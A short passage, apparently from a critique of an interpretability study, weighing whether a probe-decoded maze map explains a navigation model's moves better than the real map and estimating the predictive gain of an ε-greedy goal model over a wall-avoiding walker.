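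Overall, the decoded map still predicts the model's moves worse than the real map does. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real one. The 57.9% figure includes only the errors that the decoded map explains and leaves out the correct moves that it fails to explain. A Bayesian comparison would include both. Altering the activations changed the model's moves only when done in all layers at once, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe finds.

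The behavioural results allow a rough estimate of the missing comparison. In the densest grids, which are mazes without loops, exactly one move is optimal at each step, and the model took it 66.6% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the other three directions, an ε-greedy goal model would predict its moves 0.38 nats better per move than random choice, or about 11 nats better over thirty moves. A simple walker that avoids walls and never turns back would also achieve part of that gain, since most steps in a maze are along corridors. Measuring how much the goal adds would require scoring the walker's predictions on the same moves.
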